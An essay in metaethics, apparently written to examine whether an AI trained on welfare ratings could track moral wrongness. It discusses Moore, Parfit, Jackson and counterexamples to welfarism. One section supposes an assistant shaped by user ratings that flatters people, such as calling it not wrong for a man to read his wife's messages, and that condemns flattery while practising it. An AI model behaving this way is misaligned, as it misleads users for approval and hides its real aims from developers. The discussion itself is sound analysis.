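Unlike the labelling program, a chat assistant learned the word "wrong" before anyone rated its answers, because developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that this training might be enough for the model's words to refer. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history.

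*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) gives the example of Luke, who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, and it is all Luke has ever heard about Peano, but he is still talking about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to the man himself. The words in a language model's training text also have histories. If such a history is enough for a word to refer, the assistant's "wrong" refers to whatever our "wrong" refers to, even though nobody has ever wronged the assistant.

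Cappelen and Dever also think that an AI system's words might refer, but expect to have to revise existing theories first, because philosophers designed those theories for human speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen find the standard theories promising as they are. Neither view requires the model to be good at ethics. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, denies that current language models reason about morality, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle what the models' words refer to, since Luke hasn't reasoned about arithmetic either.

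The first of Ostertag's two doubts about the argument from history concerns intentions. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the historical account, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Luke presumably has this intention, but it is an open question whether a language model can intend anything. Someone who thinks the model's words refer could argue that it has such intentions or, as Cappelen and Deutsch do, that reference doesn't require deference to other speakers.

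The second doubt is whether a word's history is specific enough to determine what it refers to. We can explain why John developed paresis and his friends did not by pointing out that only John had untreated syphilis, which causes it. Similarly, we can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ by pointing out that only H2O was present when people used the word. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than *oxygen*, because whenever H2O was present, so was oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't clearly solve the problem. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but in an isotope-sensitive experiment she may mean something much more specific.

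This shows that history alone doesn't determine reference, for people or for machines. A model's words may still refer, since our word "water" does, and something besides history must help determine what it refers to. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposite tradition, internalism, which explains meaning by what is inside the speaker's head. On that approach, we would have to study the model's internal states as well as where its words came from.

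Ostertag's second doubt is more serious for "wrong" than for "water". When people call something wrong, somebody nearly always disapproves of it, and often somebody has been hurt or a rule has been broken. The word's history includes all of these, so that history alone can't show which of them the word refers to.

Boyd's theory does better here because it takes into account what people say with a word as well as what was present when they said it. People say that water puts out fires, which is true of H2O and false of oxygen. They also say that a whole town can approve of something wrong. That could be true if wrongness is the reduction of welfare, but not if it is the townspeople's disapproval. Unlike the labelling program, a model of human writing has been trained on many sentences like this one.

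### Words from text and behaviour from ratings

Once the model has learned to talk, developers train it further on people's ratings. Suppose that, because users like hearing that they have done nothing wrong, the assistant then tells a man that it wouldn't be wrong to read his wife's messages. If its word "wrong" still refers to what it does in human writing, the assistant has made a claim about wrongness, which is false if reading the messages is wrong. If the ratings have changed the word's reference to disapproval, the assistant's sentence may be true, but the man will misunderstand it as a claim about wrongness.

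Accumulated mistakes can change what a word refers to. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island after foreigners misunderstood it. On Boyd's theory, something similar could happen to the assistant's "wrong" if ratings became the main long-run influence on how it used the word. That seems more likely if the assistant stopped learning from human writing and learned only from ratings than if it kept learning from both.

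The change would be hard to detect from the assistant's verdicts alone. If the assistant approved of the husband's plan, it could be making a mistake about wrongness or accurately reporting what users like, much as Lonnie's choice of milk could reflect a mistake or a taste for milk. A developer could ask the assistant whether something might be wrong even if everyone approved of it. A "yes" would be some evidence that the word had kept its ordinary meaning. But the assistant might have learned that answer from philosophy books while ratings determined what it said about particular cases.

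The assistant's behaviour could also have little to do with its moral vocabulary. It might correctly say that flattering people into bad decisions is wrong, then flatter someone into a bad decision in the next conversation. Oscar and Twin-Oscar seem to mean the same thing by "right" largely because they both use the word to decide what to do. If ratings guide the assistant's behaviour and "wrong" plays no part in it, we have less reason of this kind to think the assistant means what we mean by "wrong". The argument from the word's history would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves.

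A developer therefore can't tell what the assistant is pursuing just by asking for its moral opinions, even if they sound sensible. And if the assistant's word "wrong" inherited its reference from ours, it would refer to the same property as our word, whatever that property is, so the inheritance wouldn't show whether wrongness is the reduction of welfare.

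## Whether wrongness could be a natural property at all

Even if "wrong" refers to a property, that property may not be natural. Non-naturalists argue that wrongness can't be identical to any natural property. If they are right, step 1 is false as an identity claim, and so are rival claims that identify wrongness with a property involving pleasure or social cooperation.

### The open question

G. E. Moore's argument was about goodness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that it works equally well for "ought" and "duty". It relies on the difference between closed and open questions. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who understands it knows the answer. Someone can understand "This advice will leave her worse off, but is it wrong to give it?" and still be unsure, so that question is open. By Moore's reasoning, being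 wrong and reducing welfare must therefore be different properties.

Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, applies the test to the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire something means asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Nobody who asks the original question has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, if "wrong" meant "reduces welfare", then "Is it wrong to reduce welfare?" would mean "Does reducing welfare reduce welfare?", which is not what people are asking.

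William Frankena replied in 1939 that the argument begs the question. Someone who believes that "wrong" means "reduces welfare" will find the question about the advice closed, and Moore needs some independent reason to say that she is mistaken. Frankena's objection is fair, but most fluent speakers find the question open, which is at least some evidence of what "wrong" means, since they use the word every day.

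Correct definitions aren't always obvious, though, which weakens this evidence. People who can use the word "circle" may have to think before agreeing that a circle is all the points on a flat surface at a fixed distance from a centre. Stephen Finlay adds that Moore tested only a few definitions and then generalised. If "good" has one correct definition, it has infinitely many incorrect ones, so we should expect many attempts to fail even if one eventually succeeds.

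Brink and other synthetic naturalists reply more simply that the argument affects only claims about meaning, not discovered identities such as "water is H2O". The argument doesn't affect Sturgeon's naturalism either, which offers no definition to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral naturalism reports that most metaethicists now think the argument has no force against naturalism unless someone can substantially modify or extend it. The argument still shows that the enthusiast can't establish step 1 just by insisting on a definition of "wrong".

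Moore also concedes that what we desire to desire may always be good, and that perhaps everything good is something we desire to desire. He aims to show only that we have two notions in mind, even if they always apply to the same things.

### Whether the identity would be trivial

Derek Parfit's triviality objection descends from Moore's argument. Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, explains it using the claim that when an act would maximise happiness, it is what we ought to do. Henry Sidgwick, a non-naturalist utilitarian, could mean that maximising happiness gives an act the further property of being what we ought to do. A naturalist utilitarian thinks there is no further property. Parfit infers that, on her view, the claim means only that an act that would maximise happiness would maximise happiness. Step 1 would be just as empty, yet people who argue about it are clearly arguing about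 something.

Naturalists will again compare step 1 with "water is H2O", which is informative even though it concerns only one substance. Parfit's answer, as J. L. Dowell and David Sobel reconstruct it in Kirchin's collection, is that "water is H2O" is informative because we think of water as the stuff that quenches thirst and falls as rain. Chemists discovered that the stuff with those properties also has a certain molecular structure. For step 1 to be informative in the same way, we must think of wrongness as the property that has some further feature.

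Parfit argues that the naturalist can't say what this feature is. If it is normative (it concerns what matters or what we have reason to do), then she has explained one normative property by another, which she must then reduce too, and so on without end. If the feature is natural, then we learn from step 1 only that one natural thing goes with another, and Parfit thinks this information isn't normative.

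Dowell and Sobel reply that a sentence can give people information that isn't part of its meaning. Suppose a woman knows Kofi as the neighbour who waters her plants, and Dr Mensah as the surgeon who treated her father. On a widely held theory, a name simply stands for its bearer, so "Kofi is Dr Mensah" means the same as "Kofi is Kofi". But hearing the first sentence would tell her that her neighbour had treated her father. Likewise, step 1 might tell someone that the acts she blames people for are the ones that leave others worse off. The claim would still be normative, because it contains the word "wrong", even if she learned an ordinary natural fact from it.

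In the same collection, Copp replies by distinguishing properties from concepts. He illustrates the distinction with a view he doesn't accept, that wrongness is the undermining of general welfare. On this view, the same state of affairs makes it true that torture is wrong and that torture undermines general welfare. But these are different propositions, and someone can believe one without the other, because the concept of wrongness is roughly the concept of breaking an authoritative moral standard in a way that normally deserves blame.

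This explains how step 1 can be informative, but "authoritative" is itself a normative word, so Parfit can ask what natural property authority is. Copp answers with his theory of how moral codes serve societies, so his reply depends on that theory or some other naturalistic account of authority. The reply at least stops the regress, since he doesn't need a new normative property at each stage.

Parfit also claimed that naturalism is "close to nihilism". He argued that if we could state every fact in natural terms, we could give up moral words without losing any information. Copp points out that without the concept of wrongness we could believe that torture undermines welfare but not that torture is wrong. We also couldn't understand the dispute about step 1 or adopt a policy of avoiding wrongdoing. A system that represented only welfare would have the same limits. If step 1 is true, the system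 might track wrongness perfectly, but it couldn't represent the question of whether it did.

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says he is glad to learn that Copp's version of naturalism is not close to nihilism. Copp accepts that moral facts are not natural facts if we count every true proposition as a separate fact, and insists only that no extra states of affairs make moral propositions true. So part of their disagreement is about how finely to count facts, which is a real question but doesn't affect which acts are wrong.

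### Whether facts about what matters could be natural

The normativity objection appeals directly to a difference between natural facts, which are about how things are and what causes what, and moral facts, which are about what matters and what we have reason to do. Enoch says that the normative and the natural are too different to be the same. Parfit thinks that our concepts rule out moral facts being natural facts, just as the concept of heat allowed people to discover many surprising things about heat but not that it was a cabbage.

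Copp agrees that the concept of wrongness rules out some candidates, such as a horse. But he sees no reason to think that the concept rules out every natural property, and the comparison with heat doesn't supply a reason. Mark Schroeder similarly argues that if wrongness really is too different from natural properties to be one, there should be some general truth that every reduction gets wrong, and he asks what it is.

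Schroeder also explains why normative and natural properties seem so different. He thinks we can define all normative concepts in terms of reasons. He then proposes, as a discovery and not a definition, that someone has a reason to do something just when doing it would promote the satisfaction of one of her desires. If he is right, many definitions connect normative concepts with one another, but none connects them with natural concepts. The two groups of concepts would therefore seem unrelated, even if they referred to the same properties.

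Enoch thinks non-naturalism better explains the apparent gap between the moral and the natural, because concepts of different kinds of things should be unconnected. But synthetic naturalists have always said that no definition connects the moral with the natural. Both theories predict the impression of a gap, so it is weak evidence for either.

Copp also suggests a psychological explanation of why wrongness can seem not to be a natural property. Someone who loves cats may think that cats are lovable in themselves and that no mere animal is, and so conclude that no cat could be a mere animal. Similarly, someone committed to opposing wrongdoing thinks of wrongness partly through that commitment. A description of wrongness in terms of welfare won't express the commitment, so it will seem to leave something out even if it refers to the same property. This explanation may well be true of some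 non-naturalists, but it gives no reason to accept any particular claim about which natural property wrongness is.

In *What Normativity Cannot Be*, Bedke offers what he considers the best, and perhaps the only plausible, way to repair Parfit's objection. It assumes that normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they ascribe. The concept of water does not reveal the nature of water, so chemists had to discover it. If the concept of wrongness did reveal the nature of wrongness, we could see by reflecting on the concept that its nature wasn't the reduction of welfare, and reject step 1 without further evidence. Bedke acknowledges that his assumption is highly controversial. It is harder to believe because people who understand the word "wrong" disagree about what wrongness is.

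People ordinarily assume that everyone necessarily has a reason to avoid acting wrongly. In response to the objection, Railton is willing to revise the concept so that wrongness is something people *typically* have reason to avoid. Joyce objects that giving everyone reasons is essential to the concept. He thinks that if natural facts don't give everyone reasons, and there are no other facts, we should conclude that nothing is wrong.

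There are precedents on both sides. Physicists kept the word "atom" after they had split atoms, although it originally meant something indivisible. But chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, instead of redefining it. If most people care about the property Railton describes, and social pressures reinforce their concern, then keeping the word "wrong" seems reasonable. But a torturer who cares nothing for his victims might then have no reason to stop, even though what he is doing is wrong, and many people will find that unacceptable.

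### Jackson's argument from supervenience

None of these objections refutes naturalism. Even if one did, and wrongness were not a natural property, it would probably still depend on natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Imagine a second case that is the same in every natural respect, including the amount he stole, his method, how much his customers trusted him, his use of the money, and all the consequences. It seems impossible that he acted wrongly in one case but not in the other.

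This is supervenience, which Sinclair used to argue that non-naturalists can have sensitive moral beliefs. Non-moral properties can supervene too. For example, two paintings that match in every particle must also match in the arrangement of their colours. Moral supervenience doesn't determine which natural features matter. It is consistent with theft being wrong because of the harm it does, because of the trust it breaks, or even because of the day of the week.

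Frank Jackson uses supervenience to argue that moral properties are natural after all. Take a wrong act and let $N_1$ be its complete natural description, including its circumstances and effects. By supervenience, any possible act that fits $N_1$ is wrong. Do the same for every other possible wrong act, which gives $N_2$, $N_3$ and so on, and join all the descriptions with "or". Call the result $N$. Any act that has $N$ fits one of the descriptions, so it is wrong. And any wrong act has $N$, because its own description is on the list. Therefore

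$$\text{necessarily, for every act } x:\quad x \text{ is wrong} \iff x \text{ has } N$$

Jackson adds that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property. It follows that wrongness is $N$. He also holds that $N$ is natural, because every item on the list is. The argument works even if no one knows what is on the list, and whether utilitarians or followers of Kant are right about ethics.

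Critics have objected to nearly every step of Jackson's argument. According to Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, the kind of supervenience Jackson cites is too weak to support his conclusion, and the stronger kinds that would support it are more dubious. Jackson's version compares whole possible worlds: if two worlds have the same natural facts, they have the same moral facts. This might be too weak because it allows a universe with two perfectly matching halves where a theft in one half is wrong and the matching theft in the other is not, as long as the same is true in every universe with the same natural facts. No general natural description would then fit the wrongful theft without also fitting the other. This is a logical gap in the argument, though perhaps not a serious one, since it is hard to believe that two matching thefts could differ morally.

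The step from $N$ to identity is more open to objection. Philosophers who think that being three-angled and being three-sided are two properties, because one concerns angles and the other sides, will reject it. Those who think they are one property reply that nothing could have either without the other. McNaughton, Rawling and Lovibond discuss the same issue in ethics in *Naturalism and Normativity*. McNaughton and Rawling accept supervenience but argue that Jackson's conception of properties is unsuitable for discussing normativity.

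It is also doubtful that a list of natural properties joined by "or" is itself a natural property. Scientists can study thunderstorms and teaspoons, but no science studies the property of being one or the other, and some philosophers deny that there is any such property. $N$ might be even more miscellaneous, since its list could include both a cruel joke and a forged will. The list would have a natural unity if it contained all and only the acts that reduce welfare, but Jackson's argument gives no reason to think it does.

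Supervenience is a problem for non-naturalists too, because they have to explain it. Moral differences would unsurprisingly require natural ones if moral facts were natural facts, but if moral facts are a further kind of fact, we need to know why the two can't vary independently. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, regards this as a substantial problem for non-naturalism but not necessarily a decisive one. Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau answer that moral laws connect the two kinds of fact. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen deny that the connection is absolutely necessary. They think moral principles hold with a weaker necessity, so the bank manager's theft could have been innocent in a possible world with the same natural facts but different moral principles.

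### What a learner loses without the identity

A non-naturalist can therefore accept that a learner tracks wrongness, provided that the learner tracks a natural property that belongs to exactly the wrong acts. Parfit gives the example of two concepts that necessarily apply to the number 2 alone, "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4". He says they refer to the same property in one sense of "property" and to different properties in a more fine-grained sense. In either sense, a machine that lit up only for the positive square root of 4 would light up for the only even prime.

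How reliable the learner would be depends on how firmly the two properties go together:

| Relation between welfare loss and wrongness | Can they come apart? | Why they go together |
|---|---|---|
| One property | Never | There is only one thing |
| Two properties joined by an absolutely necessary law | Never | The moral law |
| Two properties joined by a weaker moral necessity | Only if moral principles were different | The moral law |
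| Two properties that have happened to match so far | Perhaps in the next case | Luck, or a shared cause |

In the first three rows, an assistant that learned to avoid reducing welfare would avoid the same acts. The weaker necessity that Fine and Rosen propose makes little difference, because if we ask what would have happened had some harmful advice not been wrong, we naturally imagine advice that did no harm, rather than a world in which harming people for no reason is permissible. Becoming a non-naturalist would give a developer no reason to change the training data.

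However, she would have lost an explanation. Once astronomers learned that the evening star and the morning star were both Venus, they no longer had to explain why the two were always the same size. A naturalist can explain the match between welfare loss and wrongness just as easily, because she takes them to be the same property. A non-naturalist needs a moral law to explain the match, and must say how anyone could know that the law holds in kinds of cases nobody has considered. But the naturalist must also show that this identity holds in those cases. A single act that was clearly wrong and clearly did not reduce welfare would refute both the identity and the law.

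Supervenience can't fill this gap, because it guarantees the same moral status only for acts that match in every natural respect. Suppose a learner receives complete natural descriptions of ten thousand wrong acts and ten thousand innocent ones. It could join the descriptions of the wrong acts with "or" and sort all twenty thousand correctly. But the next act would almost certainly differ from all of them in some detail, if only its date, so the learner couldn't tell from the list whether it was wrong. To judge new acts, the learner must find something that wrong acts have in common, and supervenience doesn't guarantee that this will be simple enough to learn.

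Welfare loss would be a simple enough property, at least by comparison. So for someone who trains an assistant on signs of welfare, whether welfare loss and wrongness belong to exactly the same acts matters more than whether they are one property. A non-naturalist could be right about which acts are wrong while a naturalist who identifies wrongness with the wrong property is mistaken. Supervenience allows a broken promise that harms nobody to be wrong, and a painful but fair decision not to be.

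## Wrongs without loss of welfare, and losses without wrong

Suppose a learner knows how well everyone's life would go under each option, including the lives of people who never rate anything, and calls an act wrong exactly when the act reduces welfare. If it still misjudges some acts, the mistake must be in step 1, the claim that wrongness is the reduction of welfare, rather than in the ratings or the training.

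The learner could use either definition from the cousins' case. On the *loser test*, an act is wrong if it leaves somebody worse off than doing nothing would. On the *total test*, an act is wrong if some other available act would produce more welfare overall.

### Secrets and promises to the dead

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagines that a friend, dying on a desert island, makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart could do more good by giving the money to a hospital instead. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it wouldn't weaken anyone's trust in promises.

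Suppose welfare is pleasure. The friend is dead and feels nothing, and the club isn't expecting any money, so on the loser test Smart may give the money to the hospital. On the total test he must give it to the hospital, so keeping his promise would be wrong. Many people would say he ought to keep his promise.

A real case raises the same problem. Gerald Foos, a motel owner, secretly watched his guests and insisted that this was "harmless" because they didn't know. Boonin (2017) reports this claim and disputes it. If no guest ever found out, they had the same pleasures and pains as they would have had in private, and Foos presumably enjoyed watching, so on the total test it might even have been wrong of him to stop.

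Someone could argue that Foos's spying was wrong because he risked being discovered, and so risked reducing welfare. But then the wrongness of spying would depend on how well the spy hides. If Foos had hidden better, the risk might have been too small to outweigh his pleasure, and it is hard to believe that this would have made the spying acceptable.

### A child who would not otherwise have existed

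In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes Clare, who is deciding when to have a child. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease and live only to forty. If she waits two months, she will have a child without the disease who lives to eighty. Parfit expects most of us to think she ought to wait.

But waiting would not benefit the child Clare could have now, because a child conceived two months later would grow from a different egg and sperm and be a different person. The child with the disease would probably have a life well worth living, and would never exist if Clare waited. So in this case, an example of the non-identity problem, conceiving now makes nobody worse off.

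The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives other examples. In one of Parfit's, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. This policy also affects when people conceive, so those who live in the worse times would almost certainly not have existed without it. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and would very probably not have existed without the contract.

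According to the loser test, none of these people does wrong. The total test does better with Clare, since a healthy life of eighty years presumably contains more welfare than one of forty. It does less well with the slave contract. If the couple's only alternative was to have no child, the contract adds both the money and a life worth living, so it passes the total test provided nobody else loses too much.

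The total test also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion. The total test implies that it would be wrong to create the smaller, much happier population if we could create the larger one instead.

Using the average instead of the total avoids this conclusion but leads to others. It becomes wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. And if everybody alive is in torment, creating more people whose torment is slightly milder counts as an improvement.

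### Losing fairly

Some acts reduce welfare but don't seem wrong. Suppose two people apply for a job and the better candidate gets it. Her rival is miserable for months, so on the loser test she did wrong by competing. On the total test, whether she did wrong depends on who needed the job more, so if her rival had debts and would have gained slightly more from the salary, she should have let him have the job, even though he was worse at it.

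Or suppose a woman wants to end a relationship that has gone stale. Leaving would raise her welfare by 3 points and lower her partner's by 8, and nobody else is affected. Leaving would be wrong on both tests, and a chat assistant that followed welfare perfectly would have to tell her so if she asked. Most people would say she is free to leave, though she should be honest and kind about it.

A naturalist could plausibly say that only *unfair* losses are wrong, or only losses that people have a right not to suffer. But the size of a loss doesn't determine whether it is unfair. The rival would be just as miserable if the successful candidate had bribed the interviewer.

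### The surgeon and the driver

Five patients will die unless they get new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon asks whether he would give up his life for them. He refuses. The surgeon could still kill him and save the five. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, but on the total test it would be wrong not to kill him.

The loser test gives the expected answer here, but it also forbids things that many people would allow. In *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1976 question of why a driver may turn a trolley to save five people, killing one, when a surgeon may not cut up one person to save five. The loser test also forbids the driver from turning the trolley.

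Thomson's question causes trouble for more than these two tests. Suppose the surgeon could act in complete secrecy, so that nobody would become afraid of hospitals. The driver and the surgeon then each have two options. If they act, one person dies and five live. If they don't, five die and one lives. We can also suppose that all the lives at stake are equally good. Let $w$ be the complete list of everyone's welfare under each option, and let $f$ be any rule that gives a moral verdict from that list alone. Then

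$$w_{\text{driver}} = w_{\text{surgeon}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(w_{\text{driver}}) = f(w_{\text{surgeon}})$$

So every such rule must treat the driver and the surgeon alike. If turning the trolley is permissible and killing the young man is wrong, a learner with information only about welfare will get exactly one of the two cases right. Defenders of such a learner could deny that the cases differ morally, but they can't solve the problem by finding a better rule of this kind.

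### Unfair shares

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes two people who must share an income. One is disabled and gets half as much welfare from any given income as the other, who is easy to please. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and that the second person's welfare is the square root of his income. Three possible divisions are:

| Income of the disabled person | Income of the other | Welfare of the disabled person | Welfare of the other | Total |
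|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 10.61 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 11.18 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

The second division has the highest possible total, so on the total test, choosing either of the others would be wrong. As Sen points out, the disabled person then loses twice, because he gets less welfare from the same income and also gets less income. The loser test doesn't help him, since any share leaves both people better off than no income at all.

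This case counts against adding up welfare, but not against judging by welfare alone, which Sen calls *welfarism*. A welfarist could give extra weight to whoever is worse off. Sen gives other examples that no weighting can handle. A woman who is paid less than men for the same job can object that she is doing the same work, and her objection would be just as good if she were more cheerful than the men. Sen also quotes John Rawls on people who take pleasure in others' having less freedom. On the total test, their pleasure counts in favour of restricting freedom, and if enough of them enjoy it enough, the restrictions become right.

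### Accepting the verdicts

In the jockey club case, Smart says he ought to give the money to the hospital. He thinks ordinary morality is partly superstition and confusion, so he does not treat ordinary people's disagreement as an objection. Others respond similarly to other cases. Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, though he would severely punish voyeurs who are caught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Boonin accepts that the choices in the non-identity cases are not wrong if the resulting lives are worth living.

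These philosophers also need to explain why the acts *seem* wrong. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, thinks most objections to welfarism probably rest on confusing basic values with things that matter only because of their effects. For example, we care about keeping promises because it usually makes life go better, and we keep caring when it doesn't. Boonin thinks a poor quality of life normally shows that someone has been made worse off, and that we struggle to remember that it doesn't show this in the non-identity cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think it wrong to use up the resources. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that our reactions to cases such as the surgeon's come largely from automatic emotions, which may not respond to anything that matters morally.

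Smart separates whether an act is right from whether it is useful to praise it. He thinks that if someone in 1938 had saved a drowning man who turned out to be Hitler, the rescue would have been wrong. In his view we should still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages a kind of courage that usually does good. Smart also thinks that the man who gave the money to the hospital was right to do so, but that others should condemn him if they find out. If Smart is right, people's approval and disapproval shouldn't always match right and wrong. A machine that learned from people's disapproval would learn, at best, which acts it is useful to condemn.

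The best argument for accepting these verdicts is that the alternatives also have unwelcome implications. *Utilitarianism For and Against* points out that any theory that disagrees with utilitarianism requires people, in some possible case, to cause avoidable misery. In Smart's story, somebody may die because the jockey club got the money.

But these verdicts get harder to accept as the cases accumulate. Someone who accepts the verdict on the jockey club must also accept that a surgeon can have a duty to kill if the killing is secret enough. Smart admits that he would probably keep the promise himself. He also says that if his opponents insist on using "right" and "wrong" in the ordinary way, they can have those words, and he will talk about what it is most rational to do. This is a serious concession for anyone who uses his theory to defend step 1, because step 1 is a claim about what *wrongness*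 is. If ordinary people use "wrong" for something other than reducing welfare, then a learner that avoids reducing welfare may be doing the most rational thing without tracking wrongness.

### Harms that nobody feels

Another reply is that the guests and the dying friend did lose something. A desire theorist can point out that the guests wanted privacy and didn't get it, and that the friend wanted his money to go to the club. A list theorist could say that privacy, or not being betrayed, is good for people in itself. Boonin also rejects the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you.

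Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* discusses George Pitcher's proposal that to harm someone is to bring about a state of affairs contrary to their interests. On this account, a woman whose life centred on her business could be harmed if it failed after her death. This makes some apparently harmless wrongs harmful, but it also makes many innocent acts harmful, since grading students fairly or breaking up with someone would sometimes harm them.

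Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a man who would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more for a particular woman not to read it. If unsatisfied desires are losses, he loses something whenever she reads it, and perhaps more than she gains. It seems clear that she may read it anyway, because what she reads is up to her.

Counting the friend's desire also doesn't change the answer on the total test unless the desire is very important. If the hospital would produce 50 more points of welfare than the club, and the dead man loses 5 points when the promise is broken, the test still implies that Smart should break it. We could assume a loss large enough to make keeping the promise right, but then we would be using our view of what is wrong to decide how much welfare the man had lost, so the amount could no longer be evidence of the wrong.

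Widening welfare to include unfelt harms protects step 1 of the four-step argument, but it makes step 2, the claim that the signal varies with welfare, less likely to be true. Reports of feelings can't reveal harms that nobody feels. Foos's guests would have rated their stay the same if he had never watched them.

A broader definition of welfare doesn't help with Clare's case, because a child who would otherwise never have existed has no better alternative life to lose. It also doesn't distinguish the surgeon from the driver, unless being killed by a surgeon is worse for the victim than being killed by a trolley.

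### From acts to rules

A naturalist could instead apply the welfare test to rules, so that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose adoption would be best for welfare. Smart calls this view restricted utilitarianism. It handles many of the cases well. If surgeons were allowed to kill patients for their organs, people would be afraid to go to hospital. If everyone knew it was acceptable to break secret promises to the dying, such promises would comfort no one. And people are probably better off in a society that lets them compete for jobs and leave their partners, even though some get hurt.

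Smart objects that this is "rule-worship". If following a rule gives the best result in 99% of cases, and we know that the present case is in the other 1%, he sees no reason to obey it. He compares someone who still obeys it to a sailor who has carefully calculated his own position, knows the calculation is correct, and yet prefers the answer in an almanac that is sometimes wrong.

In practice we are rarely so certain. Suppose your calculation is right 95% of the time, whether or not the rule gives the best result. In 10,000 cases, breaking the rule would be best in 100, and you would notice 95 of them. But you would also wrongly decide to break the rule in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, which is 495. So when you decide to break the rule, you would be right only 95 times out of 590, or about 16% of the time. You would need to be more than 99% reliable for it to make sense to trust your calculation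 over the rule.

Smart agrees that people who might be mistaken or biased should usually follow the rules. So should an assistant with good but imperfect estimates of welfare. But if rules are a way of avoiding errors, they give no reason for obedience to a perfect learner, who makes no errors. We can explain why even a perfect learner should keep the promise only if the rules have an authority that doesn't depend on the results in the particular case, and a theory based on welfare can't easily explain where that authority comes from.

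The rules might also amount to a test of individual acts after all. If one of them is "do whatever has the best results", it will conflict with any other rule whenever following the other rule wouldn't have the best results. Restricted utilitarians such as Stephen Toulmin let us settle conflicts between rules by looking at the results, so Smart thinks their theory would then agree with his own. They can avoid this by leaving out the rule about best results, perhaps because people would apply it badly. But then the right set of rules depends on what people are like, and a society of perfect calculators might have no rule against what the surgeon does.

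As with Copp's theory, the learner would have to know how people would fare under a rule, not just after one conversation. The rules also don't solve the non-identity problem. If a society adopts a rule that people in Clare's position should wait, different people will be born, and we still have to decide whether to compare total welfare, average welfare or individual lives.

### Including rights and fairness

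The simplest way to fit the cases is to give up the idea that wrongness is only about welfare. A naturalist can hold that it is a natural property that also depends on what people have agreed to, promised and earned. Whether the young man refused to give up his organs is a natural fact, just as his blood type is. Boyd's cluster of human goods could perhaps include respect for such refusals, and on Copp's theory a justified moral code would very likely protect them. The naturalist would still have to explain "rights" and "fairness", which sound as normative as "wrong", but this is no harder than explaining "wrong", which she already had to do.

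The counterexamples count against the claim that a learner could find out what is wrong from welfare alone, but none of them refutes naturalism. Sen and Williams say that utilitarians treat people as the places where pleasures and desires are found, much as an analyst of a country's petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. Once a learner has recorded each person's welfare, it has no further use for information about who did what to whom. This applies to the versions with rules too, because welfare is still their ultimate standard for everything.

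Counting rights and fairness as parts of welfare could, with enough adjustments, make "wrongness is the reduction of welfare" fit every case. But the claim would then be true only of welfare in this broader sense, which the developer's ratings would not measure. Sen and Williams discuss a similar move by the economist Peter Hammond, who adjusts "utility" to take account of rights and admits that the result may have little to do with what individuals prefer.

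Welfare signals carry some indirect information about consent and promises. People are usually upset when someone cheats them or ignores a refusal, so a learner could discover that cheating tends to lower welfare and come to avoid it. But it would avoid cheating only because cheating upsets people. If the victim is dead, unaware or resigned to unfair treatment, there may be no upset, and the learner would then have no reason to avoid wronging them. It would also learn to avoid honest break-ups and fair exam results, which upset people just as reliably.

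Other kinds of data could fill part of the gap. A learner could read contracts, records of what people said, and complaints about unfair treatment, and a language model has already read a great many of these. It could learn from them that the young man refused and that Smart made a promise. But it would still need to know how much the refusal counts against the welfare of five patients, or the promise against the welfare of a hospital ward, and it couldn't learn this from any measurement of welfare.

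## Whether evidence can show which identity is true

Two naturalists might disagree about whether a surgeon may secretly kill one patient to save five. The first thinks wrongness is the reduction of total welfare, and the second thinks it also depends on whether people consent. They agree on all the other facts, including how much welfare each option would produce and that the patient refused. They expect the same result from every measurement, so no measurement can show which is right.

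Bayes' rule makes this precise. Write $I_1$ and $I_2$ for their two identity claims and $D$ for some data:

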